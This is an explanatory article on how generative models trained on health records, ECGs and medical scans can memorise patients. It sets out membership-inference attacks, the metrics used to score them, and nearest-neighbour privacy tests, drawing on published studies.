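# Memorisation and membership inference in generative models trained on patient records

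## What would it mean for a model to leak a patient's record?

A generative model, or generator, learns the patterns in a collection of real examples and produces new ones of the same kind. Hospitals and researchers train generators on electronic health records and on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), usually so that they can share synthetic records that resemble real patients in general without copying any one of them. However, a generator may retain details that belong to a single training record and not to patients at large, which is called memorisation. Its output may also help an outsider decide whether a given person's record was in the training data. A procedure for deciding this is called a membership-inference attack, and the people whose records trained the generator are called its members.

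Showing that someone's record was in the training data can be enough to reveal their diagnosis. For *The Health Gym*, Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on the records of 8,916 people with HIV from EuResist, a research database on HIV treatment. They put 8,916 synthetic patients online, each with 60 months of viral loads, immune-cell counts and drug regimens. An attacker who could show that a neighbour was among the 8,916 people in the training data would learn that the neighbour had HIV, even if no synthetic patient looked much like the neighbour. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* that the diagnosis need not even be a column in the data, because every record shares it.

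Kuo and colleagues checked their data before release and found that no synthetic record exactly matched a real one. They gave less weight to the question of who was in the training set, arguing that the inclusion criteria are public and that an attacker might already hold the EuResist database. But an attacker who had the database would learn nothing new about anybody's HIV status, so the concern is an attacker who doesn't have it.

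Any cohort selected by disease has the same problem. *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis* describes synthetic versions of two drug trials, with 865 and 1,516 patients, and reports that protection against membership inference was the hardest of its privacy measures to optimise.

### Records and ECGs as data

Most of an electronic health record consists of standard codes for the diagnoses, procedures and drugs from each visit. Researchers represent these codes in different ways. Yan and colleagues represented each of 188,743 patients at the University of Washington as a row of 2,662 yes/no entries, one per code; the median patient had 30 codes. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, represented each patient as a sequence of codes in the order they occurred,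 with markers for the time between them. Intensive care records also contain measurements. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, represented a stay as a grid of 2,592 numbers, covering nine variables (including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and sodium) at 288 time points, plus age, sex, race, marital status and length of stay.

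A 12-lead ECG is a set of twelve voltage traces, each a different electrical view of the same heartbeats. A ten-second recording at 500 samples a second contains 60,000 numbers. Synthetic ECGs have to get fine detail right, including the shape of the sharp spike in each beat and the variation in the gap between beats. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (Baschet, Marque and colleagues, 2026) singles out both as things to check.

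Much of the research on leakage uses three public datasets:

- MIMIC-IV holds hospital and intensive-care records from one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, count 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 intensive-care stays.
- eICU covers more than 200,000 intensive-care stays by over 139,000 patients in 2014 and 2015, at 208 US hospitals, according to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*.
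- PTB-XL has 21,799 ten-second 12-lead ECGs from 18,869 patients. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, supply diagnostic labels, age, sex, height and weight with the traces.

Public data suit this work because a researcher who trains on them knows exactly who the members are. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose a model trained on MIMIC-IV partly for that reason. However, a dataset can contain more ECGs than patients, as PTB-XL does. If one of a patient's two recordings goes into training and the other into the comparison group, the supposedly held-out record belongs to someone whose data trained the generator. Wagner and colleagues recommend a split that keeps all of a patient's ECGs on the same side.

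Most hospital data are much harder to get. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) cites attempts to obtain patient-level data from researchers who had published studies, with success rates between 0% and 58%. The introduction to *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* explains that going back to patients for consent is often impractical and that successful re-identifications have eroded trust in anonymisation. Baschet and colleagues describe a cardiovascular data platform that took one month to set up with synthetic data instead of a year and a half, though they add that systematic evidence on typical gains is limited.

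Public bodies in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea have already released synthetic health data. In September 2025 Nature reported universities' view that AI-generated medical data can bypass the usual ethics review. The custodians of MIMIC-IV are stricter, asking researchers to treat any datasets or models derived from it as sensitive and to share them only under the original agreement.

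### How the generators work

Four families of generator come up again and again in this literature.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake records, and the other network scores records as real or fake. Both improve until the scoring network can do no better than guess. The Health Gym model and all the trained models in Yan and colleagues' benchmark are GANs. GANs are known to suffer from mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of patients.

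A variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the record from that list. Its decoder, the part that rebuilds records, can then turn random lists of numbers into new patient records. Baschet and colleagues note that these models can produce imprecise samples, especially when training data are scarce.

A diffusion model is trained to recover real records from copies with noise added. To generate a record, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps.

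Autoregressive, or next-event, models predict each code in a record from the codes before it, as a language model does with text. One example is HALO, which Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested alongside a GAN, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model. Next-event models differ from the other types in two ways that matter for privacy. A user can enter the beginning of a real patient's history and have the model continue it, and the model assigns a probability to any complete record it is given.

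### What counts as a leak

"Leak" covers at least four different harms, and a generator can do badly on one and well on another.

The most obvious kind of leak is reproduction, where the generator outputs a training record or something nearly identical to it. *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications*, which describes a GAN for hospital records, gives the example of a generator reproducing a patient's national insurance number and names mode collapse as a frequent cause.

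Membership disclosure means that an attacker finds out that someone's record was in the training data. How much this reveals depends on what the people in the dataset have in common. For EuResist, membership reveals that a person has HIV. For MIMIC-IV, it reveals only that they went to the emergency department or intensive care unit of one Boston hospital at some point in fifteen years, which is of little use to an attacker.

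Tests of membership inference usually compare members with held-out patients from the same source. If that source is an HIV database, the held-out patients have HIV too. An attack that separates the two groups shows who was in the dataset, but an attacker who knew that all his targets came from an HIV database would already know their diagnoses. In a consensus process run by Pilgram and colleagues, thirteen privacy experts agreed that membership is worth measuring only where the attacker would learn something new about targets from the training population.

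In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the synthetic data to guess others. Yan and colleagues simulated this with an attacker who knows the patient's demographics and which of the 256 most common diagnoses the patient has. The attacker finds the synthetic record closest to the patient on those facts and uses its remaining diagnoses to guess the patient's.

The last harm is linkage to a named person, which the literature often calls identity disclosure. In the classic case, which involved real rather than synthetic records, Latanya Sweeney compared 81 news stories containing the word "hospitalized" with a hospital dataset that Washington State had released without names, and uniquely identified 35 patients. Zhumagambetov and colleagues retell the case to show that ZIP codes, diagnoses and admission dates can be enough to identify a patient.

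A synthetic patient has no name, so to identify someone, an attacker has to match a named person to a synthetic record that itself matches a real one. Kuo and colleagues put the chance of matching a random synthetic HIV patient to a real one at 0.041%. The estimate is low largely because they assumed the attacker would match on gender and ethnicity alone, which sorts 8,916 people into at most eight groups. An attacker who knew the dates of a patient's drug changes would have far more information to match on.

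These harms overlap only in part. Yan and colleagues ranked their generators on each kind of risk and found that the membership and linkage rankings were fairly strongly correlated (0.88), while the attribute inference ranking correlated only weakly with both.

Leakage is also hardest to define for attribute inference, because a useful medical model is supposed to make inferences about patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues use tuberculosis to illustrate the distinction. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old man with weight loss and a cough. A doctor would too, and the model would do so even if his record had never been in the training data. Now suppose that he has only high blood pressure and knee pain, neither of which suggests tuberculosis. If the model still suggests it because his record in the training data mentions it, the model has leaked information about him.

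Whether a model leaks a patient's record depends on how much that record contributed to an attacker's guess about the patient. In principle, one could remove the record, train the generator again and see whether the attacker can still make the same guess. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a model's output, builds on the same comparison. Retraining for every patient takes a lot of computation, so in practice researchers use people who were never in the data as a baseline. If an attacker guesses a diagnosis as accurately for them as for members, the patients whose records were in the training data, he has learned something about medicine or the local population, and only extra accuracy on members is a leak. Pilgram's panel agreed on this, and held that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for members.

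This definition leaves out some real injuries. An insurer could use a generator to work out that a certain mix of prescriptions usually means HIV, then turn down a man whose record was never in any training set. The panel answered that penalising accurate predictions about people outside the training data needs a broader ethical framework. That seems right as a matter of measurement, since no privacy test of the generator could protect this man.

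### Who the attacker is

What an attacker can do depends on what he knows about the target and on how much of the generator he can reach.

Most published tests assume that the attacker already knows a lot about the target. For membership inference, Yan and colleagues gave the attacker every attribute of each person being tested. Such an attacker, who could be an insurer with a claims file or a hospital employee, has little left to find out about the person, but can still try to learn whether their record was in the training data, which the record itself doesn't show.

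Attackers with the least access to the generator have only the synthetic data, as anyone who downloads the Health Gym files does. This is black-box access. Some attackers also have reference data, which are real records similar to the training data. A synthetic record may be close to the target's record because the target was in the training data or because the target is a typical patient, and reference data help attackers distinguish these cases. Zhumagambetov and colleagues call this partial black-box access. They suggest public records, social media and earlier data breaches as sources, and in one experiment they used eICU as reference data against generators trained on MIMIC-IV.

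An outsider whom the hospital allows to query a next-event model can prompt it. Tonekaboni and colleagues grade such attackers by what they can put in the prompt: nothing, then age and sex, then the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's history. The attacker may also be able to read the probabilities that the model assigns to records. *Synthesize High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model* (2023) tests its model, HALO, against an attacker with access to the model and another with only the synthetic dataset. The first labels as members the 100,000 records to which the model gives the highest probability. The second labels the 100,000 that differ least from their nearest synthetic record.

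An attacker with white-box access also has the model's parameters. Zhumagambetov and colleagues left this attacker out because such access is rare and a hospital can easily avoid granting it. That is reasonable for a hospital that publishes only data, but it does not cover a research group that posts its trained model online.

### Scoring an attack

A membership-inference attack gives each person a score, and a higher score means the person is more likely to be a member of the training set. Suppose an attacker scores three members at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The attacker picks a threshold and labels everyone who scores above it a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members labelled as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members labelled as members.

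| Accuse everyone scoring above | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0.67 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The three members and three non-members here form nine pairs. The member at 0.9 scores higher than all three non-members, the one at 0.6 higher than two and the one at 0.4 higher than one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

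The top row of the table shows a different kind of result, in which the attacker correctly claims that one person's record was in the training data. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate measures this. It is closer to what a patient would care about, since a confident claim about one person does harm even if the attacker can infer nothing about anyone else.

F1 is twice the product of precision (the share of accusations that are correct) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate), divided by their sum. Its weakness is that accusing everybody, which takes no skill, scores 0.67 (bottom row), the same as the threshold of 0.55. That score also depends on the share of targets who are members, and would fall to 0.18 if one in ten were. Pilgram's panel therefore agreed that an F1 score is meaningful only relative to the score a guesser would get.

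Published numbers can be very hard to interpret without that comparison. The highest membership risk in Yan and colleagues' benchmark was an F1 of 0.276, for a generator trained on 14,349 Vanderbilt patients who had tested positive for COVID-19. They classed this as low because it is under a third. But about 70% of their targets were members, so labelling every target a member would have scored 0.82, and labelling a random 17% as members would have scored about 0.276. An attacker who identified 16% of the members with no false positives would also have scored 0.276. The random guesses would have revealed nothing about anyone, while that attacker would have exposed about 2,300 patients.

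## Why would a generative model retain one patient's data?

An attacker can tell whose records were used in training only if the generator retains some trace of them. For diffusion models, how this happens can be derived from the training objective, which has a single best solution. A model that reached that solution would generate only training records. Real models usually fall short of it, and how far short depends mostly on how much data they had and how long they trained.

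### Diffusion training, step by step

Suppose one patient's record contains a systolic blood pressure of 130. Training adds random noise to this value. The noise level, σ (sigma), sets how large the noise tends to be, and at σ = 20 the noise might be −3. The network receives the noisy value, 127, along with the noise level, and has to predict the noise. If it predicts anything other than −3, the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the squared error. This repeats for many thousands of steps, with different patients and with noise levels that range from almost zero to high enough to obscure the original value.

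A prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the clean value. For example, subtracting predicted noise of −3 from a noisy value of 127 gives 130. Generation starts from pure noise at a high σ. The network predicts the noise, subtraction gives a guess at the clean value, and the sampler adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. This produces a slightly cleaner value at a lower σ, and the steps repeat until σ reaches zero. The final value is a synthetic patient's blood pressure. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for images, in a version that also shrinks the data a little as the noise grows, which does not affect the argument here.

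### Why a perfect fit has to copy

Suppose the training data are three patients with blood pressures of 120, 130 and 160, and the network receives a noisy value of 127, where the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 20. The noise would be +7 if the value came from the patient at 120, −3 if it came from the patient at 130, and −33 if it came from the patient at 160. Small noise is more common than large noise. For the bell-shaped noise that diffusion models use, the relative frequency is exp(−distance²/2σ²), where the distance is the gap between the noisy value and the patient's real one. This gives 0.94, 0.99 and 0.26 for the three patients in the same order. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12.

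The network can give only one answer for 127 at σ = 20. If its guess at the clean value is D, its average squared error is

0.43 (D − 120)² + 0.45 (D − 130)² + 0.12 (D − 160)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives D = 0.43 × 120 + 0.45 × 130 + 0.12 × 160, or about 129. The best denoiser therefore returns an average of the training records, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy input. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) uses the same setup for any finite training set, and *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes that this denoiser is the only global minimum of the training loss.

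At high noise this average is harmless, since it blends several patients. But if the noisy value is still 127 when σ has fallen to 1, the patient at 120 gets a weight of about two in a billion and the patient at 160 effectively none. The best guess is then 130, which is a real patient's blood pressure. Here is a complete run of the sampler with a perfect denoiser, starting from 127 at σ = 20:

| σ | Current value | Weight on 120 | Weight on 130 | Weight on 160 | Best guess |
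|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 127.0 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 129.2 |
| 10 | 128.1 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 125.9 |
| 5 | 127.0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 126.9 |
| 2 | 126.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 129.9 |
| 1 | 128.4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 130.0 |

The last step, to σ = 0, gives 130. Other starting values lead to 120 or 160, and with fine enough steps almost none lead to 125 or 140, although many people have those blood pressures. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes this as essentially retrieving the nearest training record.

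With more columns, the weight collapses onto one patient much sooner. Suppose two patients differ by 10 units on each of 100 measurements, and the noisy record comes from the first patient at σ = 20. On any single measurement, the first patient's weight is typically only 1.13 times the second's, but over all 100 the ratio is about 270,000. A ten-second ECG has far more measurements, at 60,000. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even with a larger dataset, the perfect denoiser copies unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

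### Why trained models usually stop short

Many diffusion models trained on large datasets produce new examples rather than reaching the perfect fit, partly because the perfect fit is hard to learn. At σ = 1, the best guess in the blood pressure example jumps from about 120 for a noisy value of 124.5 to about 130 for a noisy value of 125.5. A network would have to learn a jump like this between every pair of neighbouring patients. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that the perfect fit becomes irregular at low noise and argues that large learning rates keep training from settling on it. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that a given network may be unable to represent the perfect fit, or may get stuck in a worse solution during training.

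Bonnaire and colleagues measured when copying begins during training. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and counted a generated face as memorised if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training face as from its second nearest. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training face. On that rule, a model trained on 1,000 faces would begin to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 faces after about 3 million. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would start before image quality stopped improving.

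Copying begins later in training when the training set is larger. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this held even when they trained the network on every face at every step, so the delay isn't explained by faces in a small set being repeated more often. In their explanation, the network first learns a smooth approximation, which is much the same whichever faces are in the training set, and learns the sharp detail around individual faces only much later. More training examples make that detail finer and slower to learn. Larger networks reached both stages sooner. When the dataset is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent the detail and copying never begins.

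A hospital can't use the figure of 300 steps as a guide, because Bonnaire and colleagues used networks of 1 to 16 million parameters and a plain optimiser. On synthetic data, they found that Adam, which most people use in practice, gets through both stages in far fewer steps. The finding that the safe window widens with the size of the dataset should generalise, but somebody still has to stop training inside that window. Image quality doesn't show where the window ends, because it stayed flat as copying increased. In their experiments, the error on held-out images gave a warning by starting to rise some time before the copies appeared.

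### Next-event models

The perfect fit of a next-event model is easier to work out. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the code that came next in each patient's history, so a perfect fit matches the frequencies in the training data. If 1,000 histories begin with type 2 diabetes and then metformin, and 300 of those continue with high blood pressure, a perfect fit gives high blood pressure a probability of 0.3.

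Now suppose that only one history begins with diabetes, metformin and Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, and that its next code is for depression. The ideal probability of depression after that beginning is 1. The longer beginning that includes depression is also unique, so the next code also has an ideal probability of 1, and so on to the end of the record. A perfectly fitted model that reached this beginning would reproduce the rest of the patient's history exactly.

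The beginning of a patient's history quickly becomes unique. If each position could hold any of 100 equally likely codes, four codes could form 100 million histories, and a hospital with 300,000 patients would rarely see the same one twice. Real codes are far from equally likely, so common histories stay shared for longer. Trained networks also don't fit their training data exactly. A model that hasn't memorised the Gaucher patient will predict what usually happens to people with diabetes who take metformin.

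A perfectly fitted next-event model would generate the beginning of the Gaucher patient's record about as often as it occurs in the training data, which is once in several hundred thousand records. A search of a modest synthetic dataset would therefore probably miss him. An attacker who can prompt the model with that beginning doesn't need the model to generate it by chance.

### Copies of patients' scans

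The strongest evidence that generative models copy patient data comes from medical images. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Nature Biomedical Engineering, 2025), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on 242 pieces of heart CT scans, 904 knee MRIs, 1,000 brain MRIs and 10,000 chest X-rays. These models compress each image and run the diffusion process on the compressed version. The team then generated as many synthetic images as there were training images and searched them for copies.

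Comparing pixels would miss a slightly rotated copy, so a second network turned each scan into a short list of numbers. It was trained to give similar lists to a scan and its flipped or rotated versions, and different lists to different scans. A training scan counted as memorised if the correlation between its list and that of its closest synthetic scan exceeded a cut-off, set so that only 5% of training scans correlated that strongly with a held-out real scan.

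Averaged over seven combinations of model and dataset, the models memorised 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. Even a generator that just picked training scans at random would reproduce only about 63% of them in the same number of draws, so 37.2% is a larger share than it sounds. If each training scan had been equally likely to be copied, the models would have reproduced nearly half of them, so they seem to have copied some scans repeatedly and others not at all.

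The detector makes mistakes, but too few to explain these results. When Dar and colleagues ran it on real scans that were not used in training, it flagged 2.2% of the brain MRIs and 5.9% of the chest X-rays, compared with about 32% and 33% of the training scans. Radiologists then graded some of the copies. Of 50 chest X-ray copies, two experts each rejected 6 and called 6 and 13 exact, respectively. The rest had small differences, such as missing blood vessels. Of 25 heart CT copies, the experts called 16 and 22 exact. An inexact copy can still identify a patient, and Dar and colleagues cite earlier work that matched chest X-rays taken of the same person at different times, even when their condition had changed.

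They also tested other kinds of generator. This table gives the percentage of training scans that each memorised:

| Scans | Two diffusion models | Autoregressive model | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT (242) | 43.8 and 40.5 | 49.6 | 5.4 |
| Knee MRI (904) | 40.2 and 48.2 | 58.3 | 12.3 |
| Brain MRI (1,000) | 24.8 and 30.8 | 40.2 | 1.3 |
| Chest X-ray (10,000) | 32.6 (one model) | 2.6 | 3.2 |

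Dar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that diffusion models memorise more than autoencoders and GANs. The GANs did copy less, although on the three-dimensional scans they also failed to produce realistic images. But the autoregressive model, which predicts a compressed scan piece by piece, much as a next-event model predicts codes, memorised more than either diffusion model on all three kinds of three-dimensional scan. Its images were poor only on X-rays. Anyone choosing a next-event model for patient records because diffusion models have a reputation for copying would do well to check these results first.

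More data lowered the share of patients at risk, though not always the number. When the models trained for the same number of passes through their data, raising the number of chest X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000 cut the memorised share from 54.7% to 17.7%, but the count rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. When the total number of training steps stayed the same instead, the share fell to 5.7%, or about 1,100 X-rays. Bonnaire's result helps explain the difference, because the number of steps before copying begins grows with the dataset, and a fixed number of passes lengthens training by the same factor.

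Releasing more synthetic data also exposed more patients. The detector found 21% of the training set with 5,000 synthetic X-rays and 46% with 20,000, although some of the increase is false alarms, which become more common as the synthetic set grows.

Augmentation means training on altered versions of the same scans, here flipped or rotated by up to five degrees. It cut memorisation of X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6%, but in the better of the two models it cut memorisation of heart CT only from 40.5% to 36.0%. It cut memorisation of brain MRI to 6.3% but also produced unrealistic brains. A smaller network reduced memorisation for every dataset except heart CT, the smallest.

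Longer training increased the number of memorised scans in every dataset, and the standard scores for image quality and diversity did not reliably reflect this. Dar and colleagues also doubt that monitoring the error on held-out scans is enough, since memorisation can grow while that error is still falling. The face experiments were more encouraging on this point, but they looked for copies of whole images, and a model can retain parts of a record before it copies a whole one.

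An audit from September 2026 found that the effect of longer training depends on the dataset. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, pasted artificial marks into a few training images and looked for them in the output. These marks serve as canaries because they can reappear only if the model learned them in training. On images of eyes, the mark reappeared often, always as part of a copy of the original image. On chest X-rays, longer training made the output worse and less varied, but the mark never reappeared. On breast cancer tissue, a few apparent hits early in training were false alarms.

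Dataset size mattered here too. A model trained on 875 chest X-rays reproduced the marked image 47 times in 30,000 samples. With 3,500 X-rays it did so once, and with 7,001 or more it never did. That seems to conflict with Dar and colleagues, who found that a model memorised a third of 10,000 X-rays from the same public collection. But Dombrowski and Kainz counted a copy only if it included the mark, and Dar's radiologists noticed that copied X-rays tended to lose small vessels and foreign objects, so the model could have reproduced the marked patient's chest without the mark and the test would have missed it. Dombrowski and Kainz also found signs of remaining risk at 7,001 images. When they added fairly high levels of noise to the marked image and had the model remove it, the model still returned the original.

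### Which patients are most exposed

A generative model that fit its training records perfectly would expose every patient in them. When the fit is imperfect, some patients are more exposed than others, for the reason shown in the blood pressure example.

Duplicates in the training data increase a patient's weight. If the patient at 130 appears ten times, his weight for a noisy value of 127 at σ = 20 rises from 0.45 to 0.89. The best guess is then already close to 130 at a noise level where it would otherwise be a blend. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) review the causes of memorisation and list duplicates as a major trigger. To test a copy detector, they needed a model that would copy brain scans, so they added up to 15 copies of each scan, trained for longer than usual and attached a unique text description to every image.

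An isolated patient's value is barely averaged with anyone else's. At σ = 10, the best guess for a noisy value of 130 is about 126, because the patient at 120 pulls it down. For a noisy value of 160 it is 159.7. The patient at 160 is nearly unchanged at a noise level that still blurs the other two, and the function has no steep change near his value, so even a network that has learned only a smooth approximation may return it. A patient with a rare diagnosis is isolated in the same way. Scardace and colleagues cite work in which models memorised examples from small classes more than examples from large ones. Dar and colleagues suspect the same of rare scans, though they say their own study can't settle it.

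Being unique wasn't enough for a patient's data to be retained. Dombrowski and Kainz also trained generators that produce a chest X-ray to match a description, and they put marks, as canaries, on training images with either very unusual or very common descriptions. A mark that appeared on only one image never came back, however unusual its description. A mark on 20 images with unusual radiology reports came back 195 times, close to the 200 expected from a model that copied in exact proportion, and 180 of those 195 outputs were copies of entire training images. When the same number of marked images shared a common report, the mark never came back. The models tended to drop what they had seen once, so the patients most at risk were those with something unusual that the model saw repeatedly.

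In hospital data, that would describe a patient with a rare disease and many admissions. Such a patient is exposed even if the model never copies any of his records exactly. Suppose that 120 and 130 were two readings from the same man. At σ = 5 the best guess for 127 was 126.9, which matches neither reading but is a weighted average of the two. The usual test for copies flags a synthetic record that is much closer to its nearest training record than to the second nearest. It would also miss him, because if both training records are his, the two distances may be about the same.

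### From scans to codes and heartbeats

The derivation applies to any list of numbers, so it covers ECGs and the measurements in intensive care records directly. Codes are harder, because a diagnosis is either present or absent and adding a little noise to it makes no sense. One solution is to have an autoencoder turn each record into ordinary numbers and run the diffusion on those. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, tested TabSyn, which works this way, and a model that works on the table itself. They used four public tables that mix numbers and categories, none of them medical. Both models copied training rows, and copied more as training went on. The share of TabSyn's synthetic rows that counted as copies levelled off at about 20% for one table and reached 80% for another. Cutting the tables to a thousandth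 of their size made copying worse in all four. TabSyn still copies less than a perfectly fitted model would, and Fang and colleagues suggest this is partly because its decoder adds some randomness when it turns the numbers back into a row.

The percentages from scans don't carry over to patient records. Dar and colleagues trained on between 242 and 20,000 scans at a time, while MIMIC-IV has more than 360,000 patients. On the evidence above, a generator trained on all of those patients should copy a much smaller share. However, many of the datasets that hospitals most want to replace with synthetic ones are small. The two multiple sclerosis trials, for example, were about the size of the knee and brain MRI sets.

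In coded data, a match is also weaker evidence of copying when the record is short. No two people have the same knee, so a synthetic knee that matches a real one is almost certainly a copy. But a synthetic patient whose only code is high blood pressure matches thousands of real people, and the generator could have produced it without retaining data about any of them. For a record with 30 codes, the median at the University of Washington, an exact match is much stronger evidence of copying, especially if some of the codes are rare.

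Augmentation also has to suit the type of data. A flipped chest X-ray is still plausible, but a list of diagnoses cannot be flipped, and turning an ECG trace upside down changes how a cardiologist would read it. Fang and colleagues reduced copying by swapping some columns between two rows with the same label. Random swaps can produce impossible combinations, so a second version moves strongly related columns together. In hospital data, that would mean keeping a pregnancy code with the patient's sex and age.

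## What do nearest-neighbour tests measure?

Dar and colleagues found copied scans by searching for the synthetic scan nearest to each training scan. Researchers check synthetic patient records in a similar way, by measuring the distance from each one to the most similar real record. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) examined twelve companies that sell synthetic data and found that all of them used some check based on similarity to real records. Researchers expect a generator that has memorised a patient to produce records suspiciously close to that patient's. Whether a distance is suspicious depends on how close real patients are to each other and how the researcher defines distance.

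### Distance to the closest record

The distance to closest record (DCR) of a synthetic record s is its distance d to the nearest training record r:

DCR(s) = min d(s, r), over all training records r

The three patients from the last section have systolic blood pressures of 120, 130 and 160. A synthetic patient at 129 has a distance to closest record (DCR) of 1. One at 130 has a DCR of 0, which means an exact match.

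The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides that distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record:

NNDR(s) = d(s, nearest) / d(s, second nearest)

The ratio runs from 0 to 1. The synthetic patient at 129 is 1 away from the patient at 130 and 9 away from the patient at 120, which gives 0.11. A synthetic patient at 161 also has a DCR of 1, but its second-nearest training patient is 31 away, so its ratio is 0.03. A low ratio therefore means that a synthetic record is close to one isolated patient. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) notes that such outliers are more vulnerable to attack.

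Every synthetic record has its own DCR and NNDR, so researchers summarise them across the dataset, usually with the mean, the median or the fifth percentile (the value that 5% of records fall below).

### The held-out comparison

A small distance between a synthetic record and a real one means little by itself, because unrelated patients can have similar records. *PSyGenTAB* (2026), a framework for generating clinical tables, treats a higher distance to closest record (DCR) as a sign that nobody could closely reconstruct a real patient's profile. But if a hospital's routine admissions all look alike, a faithful generator has to produce records close to real ones, even without memorising any.

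Held-out records provide a baseline for judging how close synthetic records are to the training data. A generator that has learned only what patients have in common should produce records that are no closer to its training patients than to other patients from the same hospital. One way to check this is to find each synthetic record's nearest real neighbour and count how often it is a training record. With equal numbers of training and held-out records, the expected share is about half. With 8,000 training records and 2,000 held-out ones, it is 80%. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) subtracts the expected share from the observed one, so a result of 84% in this example would become 0.04.

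Companies tend to use a pass/fail version of the test. It computes the distance from each synthetic record and each held-out record to the nearest training record. The synthetic data pass if the fifth percentile of their distances is at least as high as that of the held-out data. Companies often add the same test for the nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) and a rule that the synthetic data may contain no more exact matches with the training data than the held-out data do.

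Steier and colleagues write that a higher nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) against training records than against held-out ones indicates a leak. By their own definition, low ratios are worrying, so a lower ratio against training records should indicate a leak.

In *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) scored the real training data as if it were synthetic, with held-out data as the reference, and called the result a worst-case baseline for memorisation. But the training and held-out records come from different patients, so this baseline is the ordinary distance between two groups of real patients. A generator that matches it does about as well as data from new patients would.

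### Adversarial accuracy and the gap

Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy (AA) uses distances in both directions. A researcher takes equal numbers of real and synthetic records and finds each record's nearest neighbour of its own kind and of the other kind. The score is the average of two shares:

AA = ½ × (share of real records with d(real, synthetic) > d(real, other real) + share of synthetic records with d(synthetic, real) > d(synthetic, other synthetic))

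If the synthetic patients are at 121, 131 and 161, every real patient is 1 away from a synthetic one and at least 10 away from another real one. Every synthetic patient is likewise 1 away from a real one and at least 10 away from another synthetic one, so both shares are 0 and AA is 0. If real and synthetic records are thoroughly mixed, a record's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be real or synthetic, and AA is 0.5. If the synthetic records look nothing like real ones, AA is 1.

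To detect overfitting, a researcher calculates AA once against the training data and once against held-out data, and subtracts the first from the second. Steier and colleagues describe the three typical outcomes:

| Generator | AA, training data | AA, held-out data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its training records | near 0 | about 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| Realistic, no copying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrealistic | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

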